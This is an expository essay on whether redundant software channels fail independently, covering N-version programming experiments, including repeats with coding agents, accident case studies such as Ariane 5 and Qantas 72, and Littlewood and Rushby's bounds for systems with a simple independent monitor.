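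An assessor can always say that two channels, either of which can act alone, fail together no more often than the better one fails. Any stronger claim needs evidence about the failures they share. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth having given this limit. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340, but their certification did not rely on it.

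## Do separately written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who proposed the method with Liming Chen in 1978, hoped that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake. He suggested that voting might then make the software highly reliable even if the versions had not been tested extensively.

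### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal and from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

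The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no answers, including intermediate results. A run counted as a failure if the program crashed or any answer differed from a reference program's.

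The students could consult textbooks but not each other. They tested their own programs and then submitted them to an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such events correspond to about twenty years of use.

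Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates. The actual number was 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

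For a system with two channels, such as the reactor's shutdown system, the more useful figure is how often a pair of programs fails together. An average pair failed together on 13 inputs in a million, calculated from Knight and Leveson's counts. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes that the programs fail independently, gives 0.36 in a million, which is too low by a factor of about 36.

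Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required comparisons of limited precision, so some borderline cases came out wrong. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. That mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

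Similar backgrounds among the programmers do not explain the shared mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that programs could fail on the same inputs even when their mistakes were different, because some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the task. This finding fits Eckhardt and Lee's model.

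### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, published a series of objections. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics objected mainly that the students had followed a casual process instead of the disciplined one developed at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed UCLA's own published descriptions of the method. The students' programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, while those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27 percent, although that experiment used only 100 inputs, which may have been deliberately difficult. A stricter process might have produced better programs, but the critics had no data showing that it would make the remaining failures independent.

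The criticism of the acceptance test is fairer. A fault that causes one failure in 1,000 inputs has an 82 percent chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures were not thorough enough for life-critical software, but said that the acceptance test was only a screen, since the programmers had already done their own testing.

A harder test would have removed the worst programs, but the rest would still have failed together far more often than if their failures were independent. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) recalculated the results without the least reliable programs. With the worst ten removed, an average program fails on about 58 inputs in a million, and an average group of three, deciding by majority vote, fails on about one in a million. If the remaining programs failed independently,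 a group of three would fail on about one input in 100 million.

The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment where six teams wrote flight control software in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only two were identical. Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, not faults, and that the UCLA group had not published failure rates. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are small, but they fit the 1986 paper's suggestion that testing removes one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

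Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when the faulty versions agree, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that, by Joseph's standard, a program could achieve any level of reliability by stopping on every run. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 answers and got the same results. Joseph's distinction still matters where stopping is safe. On Swedish railways, for example, two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red.

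Both sides worked with small programs. Knight and Leveson's averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288, while a medium-sized program has at least 50,000, so neither experiment can show how strongly failures depend on each other in large systems. Knight and Leveson had already limited their 1986 conclusion to the one program they studied, and that conclusion stands. A NASA group that included Kelly later rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent for a different program.

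### Two experiments with aircraft sensors

In the NASA experiment, programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors and has to keep working when some of them fail (Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

Littlewood and colleagues separated the results by the state of the sensors. The table converts their figures to failures per million inputs. A voting triple is a group of three versions that fails when at least two of them fail. The last column shows the highest rate that independence would allow, which is three times the square of the average failure rate because a triple contains three pairs.

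| Sensors already failed | Another sensor fails | Single version | Voting triple | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 0.7 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 0.004 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 122 |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 2,500 |

In the four states where single versions failed on fewer than 500 inputs in a million, voting reduced failures by a factor of two to five, but the failure rate of triples was still 200 to 4,000 times the limit for independent failures. In the other two states, the rate was close to the limit or below it. This does not show independence, because the limit assumes equally reliable versions. One version caused more than half of all the failures, so the expected rate under independence would be lower than the limit.

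Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) reports a second experiment with the same task. Lyu was one of the critics of the 1986 experiment. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the program in C from a corrected specification. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 inputs, the programs ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty never failed, and the other four each failed between 2 and 2,760 times.

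Pairs of programs failed together on 57 inputs, close to the figure of about 63 that independence would predict, but only because positive and negative dependence happened to cancel out in the total. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, against 8 expected under independence. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, against 17 expected, because different conditions triggered their faults.

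Cai and colleagues calculated that three versions voting together were about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. They divided the 57 shared failures by the 5,984 possible triples, which counts each failure once. But each pair of versions belongs to 32 triples, and a failure shared by that pair defeats all 32. Correcting for this reduces the improvement to about 460 times. This is still by far the best result for voting in any of these experiments, but it depends on four faulty programs out of 34.

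### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that the practical question is whether to spend a fixed budget on one version or three. Three versions of ordinary quality may be more reliable than a single version that gets all the money, even if they fail together more often than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson's data support this to some extent. Their average program failed on 698 inputs in a million, and their average group of three failed on 37, about 19 times fewer. To match that, a developer who spent three times the usual budget on one program would have to make it 19 times more reliable.

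Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found that it can grow or shrink. When they removed Knight and Leveson's worst programs one at a time, the improvement from voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten. In the NASA data, voting generally helped least in the states where the versions were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the results still show that a developer cannot assume voting will be the better investment.

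Single versions also vary widely in reliability. Eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed less often than the average set of three programs that voted on the output. A developer who could identify one of those eight would have little need for voting, but identifying them took the million-input test.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to multiply the cost of a project. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs on their own) have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agent systems running 23 AI models. Each combination of agent system and model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 attempts.

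They kept the 200-input acceptance test and the million random inputs. Twelve attempts did not produce the required program. Five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers in the acceptance test. Of the 48 that passed, 27 never failed on the million inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469 of them.

At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages or agent systems did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems.

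Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible voting triples. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 triples never failed. If the programs failed independently, we would expect 115.36 coincidences across the 1,128 possible pairs, or about 0.1 per pair. A triple contains three pairs, so it would fail on about 0.3 inputs in a million. The actual average was more than 400 times higher.

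The next table makes the same comparison for the three experiments that report enough detail. All failures are per million inputs.

| Experiment | Single version | Voting triple | Triple if independent | Actual improvement | Improvement if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 698 | 37 | 1.1 | 19-fold | 640-fold |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,390 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 460-fold | 410-fold |
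| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 0.3 | 3-fold | 1,260-fold |

Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting helped on average, as Hatton would have expected. But the improvement was a factor of three, far less than the more than thousandfold improvement predicted by multiplying failure rates as if the programs failed independently.

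Even that factor depends heavily on one bad program. The published counts fit a simple explanation, in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs and one other pair shares ten further failures. Any triple containing at least two of the 18 would then fail on all 419 inputs. There are 5,406 such triples, and 46 more contain the other pair. The total of 5,452 matches the number of triples that failed at least once.

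The 18 appear to include the program with 10,469 failures. Almost none of its other failures were shared with another program, so the two other members of a triple could outvote it. Without that program, the average would be 173 failures for a single program and about 123 for a triple. Voting was good at removing one poor program's unusual mistakes but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

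Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve AI models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 88 percent of these programs passed every further test for their problem. Voting among three programs raised this to 90 percent, and voting among five raised it to 91 percent.

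Triples of programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independence would have given, or 27 percent if all three programs came from the same model. Asking the models to be unconventional made almost no difference. The best combination of two models reached 97 percent, but the best single model reached 98 percent, so for these problems choosing the best model would have been more effective than voting. However, Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and stronger models shared fewer failures with the others.

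### Hard tasks and unclear specifications

Nearly all the shared failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points and checked its radius. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter can contain them, so the programs could conclude that the points did not fit when they did. The Rust programs made mistakes only on these two conditions, yet they account for 419 of the 429 shared failures.

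Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation does not fit the circle mistake, because the question is clear and the programs answered it incorrectly. They did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, which involve angles, because the specification does not state whether to measure the angle inside a corner or outside it. The choice makes no difference with exact numbers, but it can change the answer when numbers are compared with limited precision.

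Ambiguous specifications caused more of the trouble in other experiments. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 faults in a twenty-version experiment, of which seven were similar in several versions. Proper testing would easily have caught all but two of those seven, and ambiguities in the specification caused those two. The corrected specification may partly explain why the Hong Kong programs shared so few failures, although Cai and colleagues also credit better-trained programmers and a better-controlled process.

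Programmers can also make the same mistakes in easy parts of a task. During development in Hong Kong, 13 of the 34 programs had the same kind of error in the comparatively simple display routine. Four teams also forgot to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake that eleven teams in the NASA experiment had made 17 years earlier.

Comparing the versions before installing any of them may be more useful than having them vote in service. The circle mistake affected about one input in 2,400, so 10,000 random inputs would have had a 98 percent chance of including at least one affected input. On that input, the 18 faulty programs would have disagreed with the other 30, and an engineer who investigated could have corrected all 18. Comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every version makes, so Knight and Leveson warned against treating agreement between two programs as proof that both are correct.

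## How have redundant systems with clean records failed in service?

Unlike researchers who can run programs on a million test inputs and count every failure, accident investigators usually have a single event to study, but they can work out in detail why the backups did not help. This section examines four events in which the systems had backups and seemed to have long clean records: a rocket launch in 1996, an airline flight in 2008, a failure of UK air traffic control in 2023 and a fault in airliner computers that came to light in 2025.

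### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. Two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software ran in parallel to measure its orientation and movement. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby. The units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, particularly in their software, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) confirms that the failure on this flight had never happened on Ariane 4.

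The fault was in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart quickly. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change working software.

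The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the other three would stay within range.

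After any such error, the specification required the inertial unit to shut down its processor. That is sensible for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. Here, neither unit had a hardware fault. The standby unit reached the limit first and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

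By the rule of three, even 100 clean flights on Ariane 4 would have supported only the claim that the units fail on at most 3 percent of flights. Across those flights, the alignment routine would have run after lift-off for little more than an hour in total. A longer record would not have helped either, because all the demands that mattered were new on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4's trajectory, the number could not reach the limit, but when investigators simulated the actual flight of Ariane 5, the failure occurred again.

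A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. Nobody ran one, because the units' specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory and the full-flight simulations used a software model instead of the real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended testing with real equipment and realistic flight data, and switching off the alignment routine at lift-off. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate after an error, and that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

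### Qantas flight 72

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 315 people on board. It pitched down even though two of its three redundant air data inertial reference units worked normally throughout. These units supplied the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air).

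The computers compared the three values for angle of attack. If they agreed, the computers used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), this dealt with a single false reading, or spike, but not with several spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

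Unit 1 began sending spikes at 12:40 local time. Two minutes later, the computers acted on false angle-of-attack data and pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

The two healthy units could not prevent this because the flaw was in the rule for choosing between the readings. Redundant channels need such a rule, and a fault in it can cancel the benefit of redundancy. When Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the flaw.

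Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the spikes and then redesigned the rule. The maker of the units improved their self-tests, which had not been designed to detect this type of error. It could do little about the original cause because the investigators never established it. They considered whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip, but found too little evidence to confirm it.

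A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours, and flight 72 was the only known case of the flaw leading to a pitch-down. The spikes had occurred three times in over 128 million hours of operation, counting each unit separately. Two of the three, in September 2006 and on flight 72, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. That would be a remarkable coincidence if all units were equally prone to the problem, and the ATSB thought it likely that only a small number were susceptible. Fleet-wide hours give a fair average failure rate, but they can greatly understate the risk from a susceptible unit.

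### UK air traffic control in August 2023

NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, processes incoming flight plans on a main system with a backup. According to The Stack, the system had run continuously since September 2018 and handled more than 15 million plans. iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* reports, from NATS's own account, that the main system and the backup had never both failed in that time.

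On 28 August 2023, the system received a plan containing two waypoints (named positions on a route) that had the same name and were both outside UK airspace. To extract the UK part of the route, the software looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. The plan did not list the exit point, so the software searched for nearby waypoints beyond it. It matched the name to the wrong one of the two waypoints and used that as the exit. There was no valid UK section between the entry point and this false exit.

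The software then raised a critical exception, and the main system took itself out of service. The backup took over, processed the same plan and stopped for the same reason. A third copy would have done the same. Controllers had to process plans by hand, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights.

NATS (2023) reported that safety was maintained throughout. Stopping is a cautious response when software cannot interpret a flight plan, because a wrong route could mislead a controller. But as with Ariane 5, the designers had the whole computer stop and its twin take over, which helps only if the twin is likely to do better. If the software had set that one plan aside for a person to check, both systems could have kept running. Nine days after the failure, NATS announced that it had introduced a fix to prevent a repeat.

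### The A320 directive

The most recent of the four events is also the least understood. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The plane lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the official record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) control the A320's pitch and roll. Three other computers can move the elevators, and Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) explains that all five cross-check one another. The French investigation bureau's preliminary notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, reports that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds, likely during a switch between ELACs. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the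 movement, so the remaining equipment limited the harm. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reports that JetBlue identified the second ELAC as faulty and replaced it.

Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) told airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Energetic particles can change a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, in a computer's memory. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions of the software did not have the problem.

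Regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, still bans L104 on these aircraft but also allows approved later versions.

Redundancy should handle a single particle well, because the particle disturbs only one computer. But airlines had to change the software in both ELACs on each aircraft, so both had the same weakness. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who helped write the standard for airliner software, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, and that the software itself did too little to protect important data. He presents this as a guess in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), since Airbus had not published the cause.

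Even the sun's role is uncertain. Airbus (2025) publicly referred to "intense solar radiation", but the University of Surrey found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system are another possible cause.

The A320 family has been in service since 1988, but most of its record comes from flying with software other than ELAC L104. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* notes that L104 had been introduced as a safety improvement. If all 6,000 aircraft had flown with it for eight hours a day for a year without failure, those 17.5 million hours would support a claim of no more than one failure in 5.8 million hours. The worst case Airbus describes could destroy an aircraft, so the relevant target is one failure in a billion hours.

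### Did the failures contradict the records?

Much of the earlier record for Ariane 5 and the A320 came from different conditions or software. The records of the A330 and the UK flight-plan system are more relevant, because those systems were doing their usual work when they failed. The table shows the highest failure rates compatible with those two records at 95 percent confidence. It counts all 28 million flight hours as if they came before the accident, which makes the record look slightly better than it was.

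| System | Record | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A330/A340 angle-of-attack check | 28 million flight hours | 1 in 9.3 million hours | 1 in 5.9 million hours |
| UK flight-plan system, main and backup together | 15 million flight plans | 1 in 5 million plans | 1 in 3.2 million plans |

The loss of both computers was consistent with the UK system's record of almost five years without such a failure. From that record, NATS could have claimed with 95 percent confidence only that it would happen no more than once in 20 months on average, or once in about 5 million plans at the system's rate of about 3 million a year. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would have given even odds of another five years without such a failure.

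The failure would have contradicted a much stronger claim, that the backup made a complete stop a once-in-a-thousand-years event. If that were true, the chance of seeing one in the first five years would have been about 0.5 percent. But the claim would have depended on the two computers failing independently, which the clean record did not show. iTnews calls the failure a "one in 15 million chance". That is a reasonable estimate from one failure in 15 million plans, but after a single failure the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

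The significance of the A330 result depends on how severe the failure could have been. The ATSB classified it as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, because a worse outcome was very unlikely. The usual limit for hazardous failures is about one in 10 million flight hours. The observed rate of one event in 28 million hours is within that limit, as the investigators pointed out. But the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, one in 5.9 million hours, is above the limit, so the record does not show with 95 percent confidence that the aircraft met the requirement. If the limit had been the one for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, an aircraft that met it would have had less than a 3 percent chance of an event in 28 million hours. The event would then have been fairly strong evidence that the aircraft had missed the limit.

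Flight 72 would not count against the service record that Daniels and Tudor cite for airliner software, because the aircraft landed safely and the flaw was in the rule's design.

### How often do backups work?

Investigators write long reports when redundancy fails, but when a backup takes over and the aircraft lands normally, the only record may be a maintenance entry. Accident reports can therefore show how backups fail, but estimating how often they fail also requires counting the times they worked.

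The A330's air data units produced spikes on three known occasions. One caused an upset, and the ATSB found that the other two did not. One upset in three cases is statistically compatible with a probability anywhere from 1 to 91 percent that such spikes cause an upset. One of the two harmless cases came eleven weeks after the accident, so the new crew procedures may have helped prevent an upset.

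Ordinary breakdowns are far more common than this rare type of failure. If each unit stopped working once every 20,000 hours on average, the 128 million hours of operation would include about 6,400 breakdowns. In nearly all of them, the remaining units would have kept supplying the aircraft with data. The report on flight 72 does not cover such breakdowns.

Changed bits in memory are a better-documented example. During a solar storm in November 2025, radiation at 40,000 feet reached almost ten times its normal level. ADS's *UK space weather probes capture solar radiation spike* reports an estimate of about 60 changed bits per hour for each gigabyte of memory at the peak. The normal rate would be roughly six. At that normal rate, if each ELAC had one megabyte of memory and 6,000 aircraft flew eight hours a day, particles would change a bit in one of their ELACs nearly 600 times a day.

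This calculation is rough because the rate varies with the type of memory and many changed bits have no effect, but disturbances must still be far more common than upsets like JetBlue's. According to *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from Australia's nuclear science agency, ANSTO, redundancy, error-correcting codes and other precautions catch most of these errors. A low accident rate therefore does not mean the backups are rarely needed.

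Manufacturers could measure this more directly. Daniels helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380. The software kept three copies of all critical data. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software restored it from the others and added one to a permanent count. Daniels would like to know how often such corruption happens in practice. With totals from a whole fleet, engineers could compare the errors the software corrected with any that caused trouble.

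For physical equipment in oil and gas installations, Hauge and colleagues suggest beta factors of 11 to 20 percent. By that estimate, when one component fails, an identical backup would still work roughly 80 to 89 percent of the time. The share may be different in aircraft and nuclear plants.

These figures do not apply to identical copies of a program, which share every design fault. For faults like those in Ariane 5 and the UK flight-plan system, the beta factor is close to 100 percent.

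## How much can an independent monitor or override add?

An identical backup repeats the design faults of the original, as Ariane 5's second inertial unit did. A monitor can avoid this by doing a different and much simpler job than the system it checks.

### Checkers, fallbacks and shutdown systems

One design for driverless cars has three parts: a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer, which usually relies on machine learning, interprets camera and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a manoeuvre. The checker tests the proposal against safety rules. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a version in which a selector then sends the proposal to the controls, rejects it or switches to the fallback, which might simply stop the car.

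The checker can use a short rule, but it has to act early. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 3 metres before the brakes come on and another 22.5 metres while braking. So the checker has to step in before the gap shrinks to 25.5 metres, even if the doer might still have braked in time.

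The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, applies the same idea to control systems in general. A high-performance controller runs the machine while a simple switch monitors the machine's state. Engineers work out in advance the states from which a simpler, well-understood controller can recover, and the switch puts that controller in charge when the machine is about to leave those states. Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance and use it for functions that are too complex to verify fully before flight.

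A separate shutdown system takes no commands from the main system and monitors the plant directly. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes two protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, while the secondary one is hard-wired and does much less.

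Independent monitors and overrides work best where the system can safely stop. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its monitors usually shut off a faulty unit and leave other equipment to take over. This replaces a wrong output with a missing one, which helps only if the aircraft can manage without that unit's output.

### Why a simple monitor is easier to analyse

Littlewood and Rushby think it might have been possible to claim that the hard-wired system at Sizewell B contained no faults, though nobody thought that claim plausible for the 100,000 lines of code there. A monitor may be small enough for engineers to test every input or completely prove it correct. Software tools can also generate a monitor directly from a formal statement of the rule it must enforce.

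Timing is one area where simplicity helps. A flight control computer has to finish each calculation before a deadline, so engineers need to know the longest time the calculation can take. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood propose two channels. The first has every function and uses all the features that make modern processors fast. Its running time is hard to predict, so engineers measure many runs and add a safety margin, without knowing whether they have seen the slowest case.

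The second channel runs only the critical calculations, starting them at fixed times, and avoids most of the processor's advanced features. Engineers can then calculate an upper limit on its running time from the code and a model of the processor. This limit may be far longer than any running time they observe, so the second channel has to be given less work.

A monitor's simplicity also lets makers concentrate their effort on it. Aircraft guidelines cited by Littlewood and Rushby allow a system that needs the highest level of assurance to combine a monitor developed to that level with a main channel developed to the third-highest level.

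### Multiplying a failure by a fault

Suppose channel A fails on a demand with probability *p*. Channel B is much simpler, and has probability *q* of containing a fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of both failing on the same demand is at most *p* × *q*.

The derivation has two steps. Channel B can fail only if it contains a fault, so

P(A fails and B fails) ≤ P(A fails and B contains a fault)

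Whether B contains a fault was settled when its makers finished it, and it does not vary from one demand to the next. If *p* is known, learning that B has a fault therefore does not change the chance that A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(A fails and B contains a fault) = *p* × *q*

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault, the bound is one in 10 million.

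Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities is wrong when some demands are hard for both channels. This bound still holds in that case, because Littlewood and Rushby already assume the worst case, in which a faulty B fails on every demand where A fails.

One in 10 million is the probability of failure an assessor should assign to the pair, but the pair would not fail at that rate over the long run in any plant. If B has no fault, the pair never fails, but if B has one, the pair may fail as often as A alone, which is once in 10,000 demands.

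The value of *q* is harder to justify than the value of *p*. Like any claim about freedom from faults, it has to come from analysis of the design and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible for well-verified channels. Justifying a value of one in 1,000 from experience alone would require 3,000 similar channels known to be free of faults.

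### When the doubts are linked

The derivation treats *p* and *q* as known, but an assessor has only estimates, and evidence that lowers confidence in one channel may also lower confidence in the other. If channel A fails a test because its developers misread the safety requirements, the assessor should also trust channel B less, because its developers worked from the same requirements.

A small doubt of this kind can greatly raise the estimated probability that both fail. Suppose an assessor is 99 percent sure that everyone understood the requirements. If they did, *p* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 1,000. If they did not, *p* is one in 100 and *q* is one in two. The correct method is to multiply *p* and *q* within each case and then average the results, which gives a joint failure probability of about one in 20,000. Averaging *p* and *q* separately before multiplying gives about one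 in 840,000.

Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to collect all such shared doubts in one number, *C*, and to assume that a shared mistake would make the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

For *C* they suggest one in 100,000, the lowest probability of common-cause failure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming. The first row of the table is their own example, and the second comes from the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*.

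| A fails (*p*) | B contains a fault (*q*) | *p* × *q* | With *C* = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 99,900 |

From the second row on, better channels hardly improve the result, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from *C*. Littlewood and Rushby concede that their treatment may be too crude for systems that need extreme reliability, since a shared mistake would rarely make a system fail every time. Doubts about the two channels may also be less closely linked for some kinds of failure. Burns and Littlewood argue that doubts about timing are separate when engineers measure one channel's timing and calculate the other's.

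Another approach needs no assumption about how the doubts are related. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, extends the analysis of the assessor's uncertainty and derives the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent sure that *p* is below one in 10,000 and 90 percent sure that *q* is below one in 10,000 can be at least 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

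### Shared parts and the wrong rule

For systems that work continuously, the same reasoning applies, with the main system's rate of dangerous failures in place of *p*. Suppose a flight computer gives a dangerous command once in 10 million hours and its monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of having a relevant fault. Dangerous commands then get past the monitor at most once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate allowed by the airliner target. But if both read the same sensor, and its wrong readings cause both to fail once in 100 million hours, the combined rate is about once in 99 million hours, or about ten times the rate the target allows.

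A wrong assumption shared by a system and its monitor can do as much damage as a shared sensor. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that seemed healthier took charge, but a fault stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same wrong test for a healthy computer had therefore disabled both the pumping and the alarm. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

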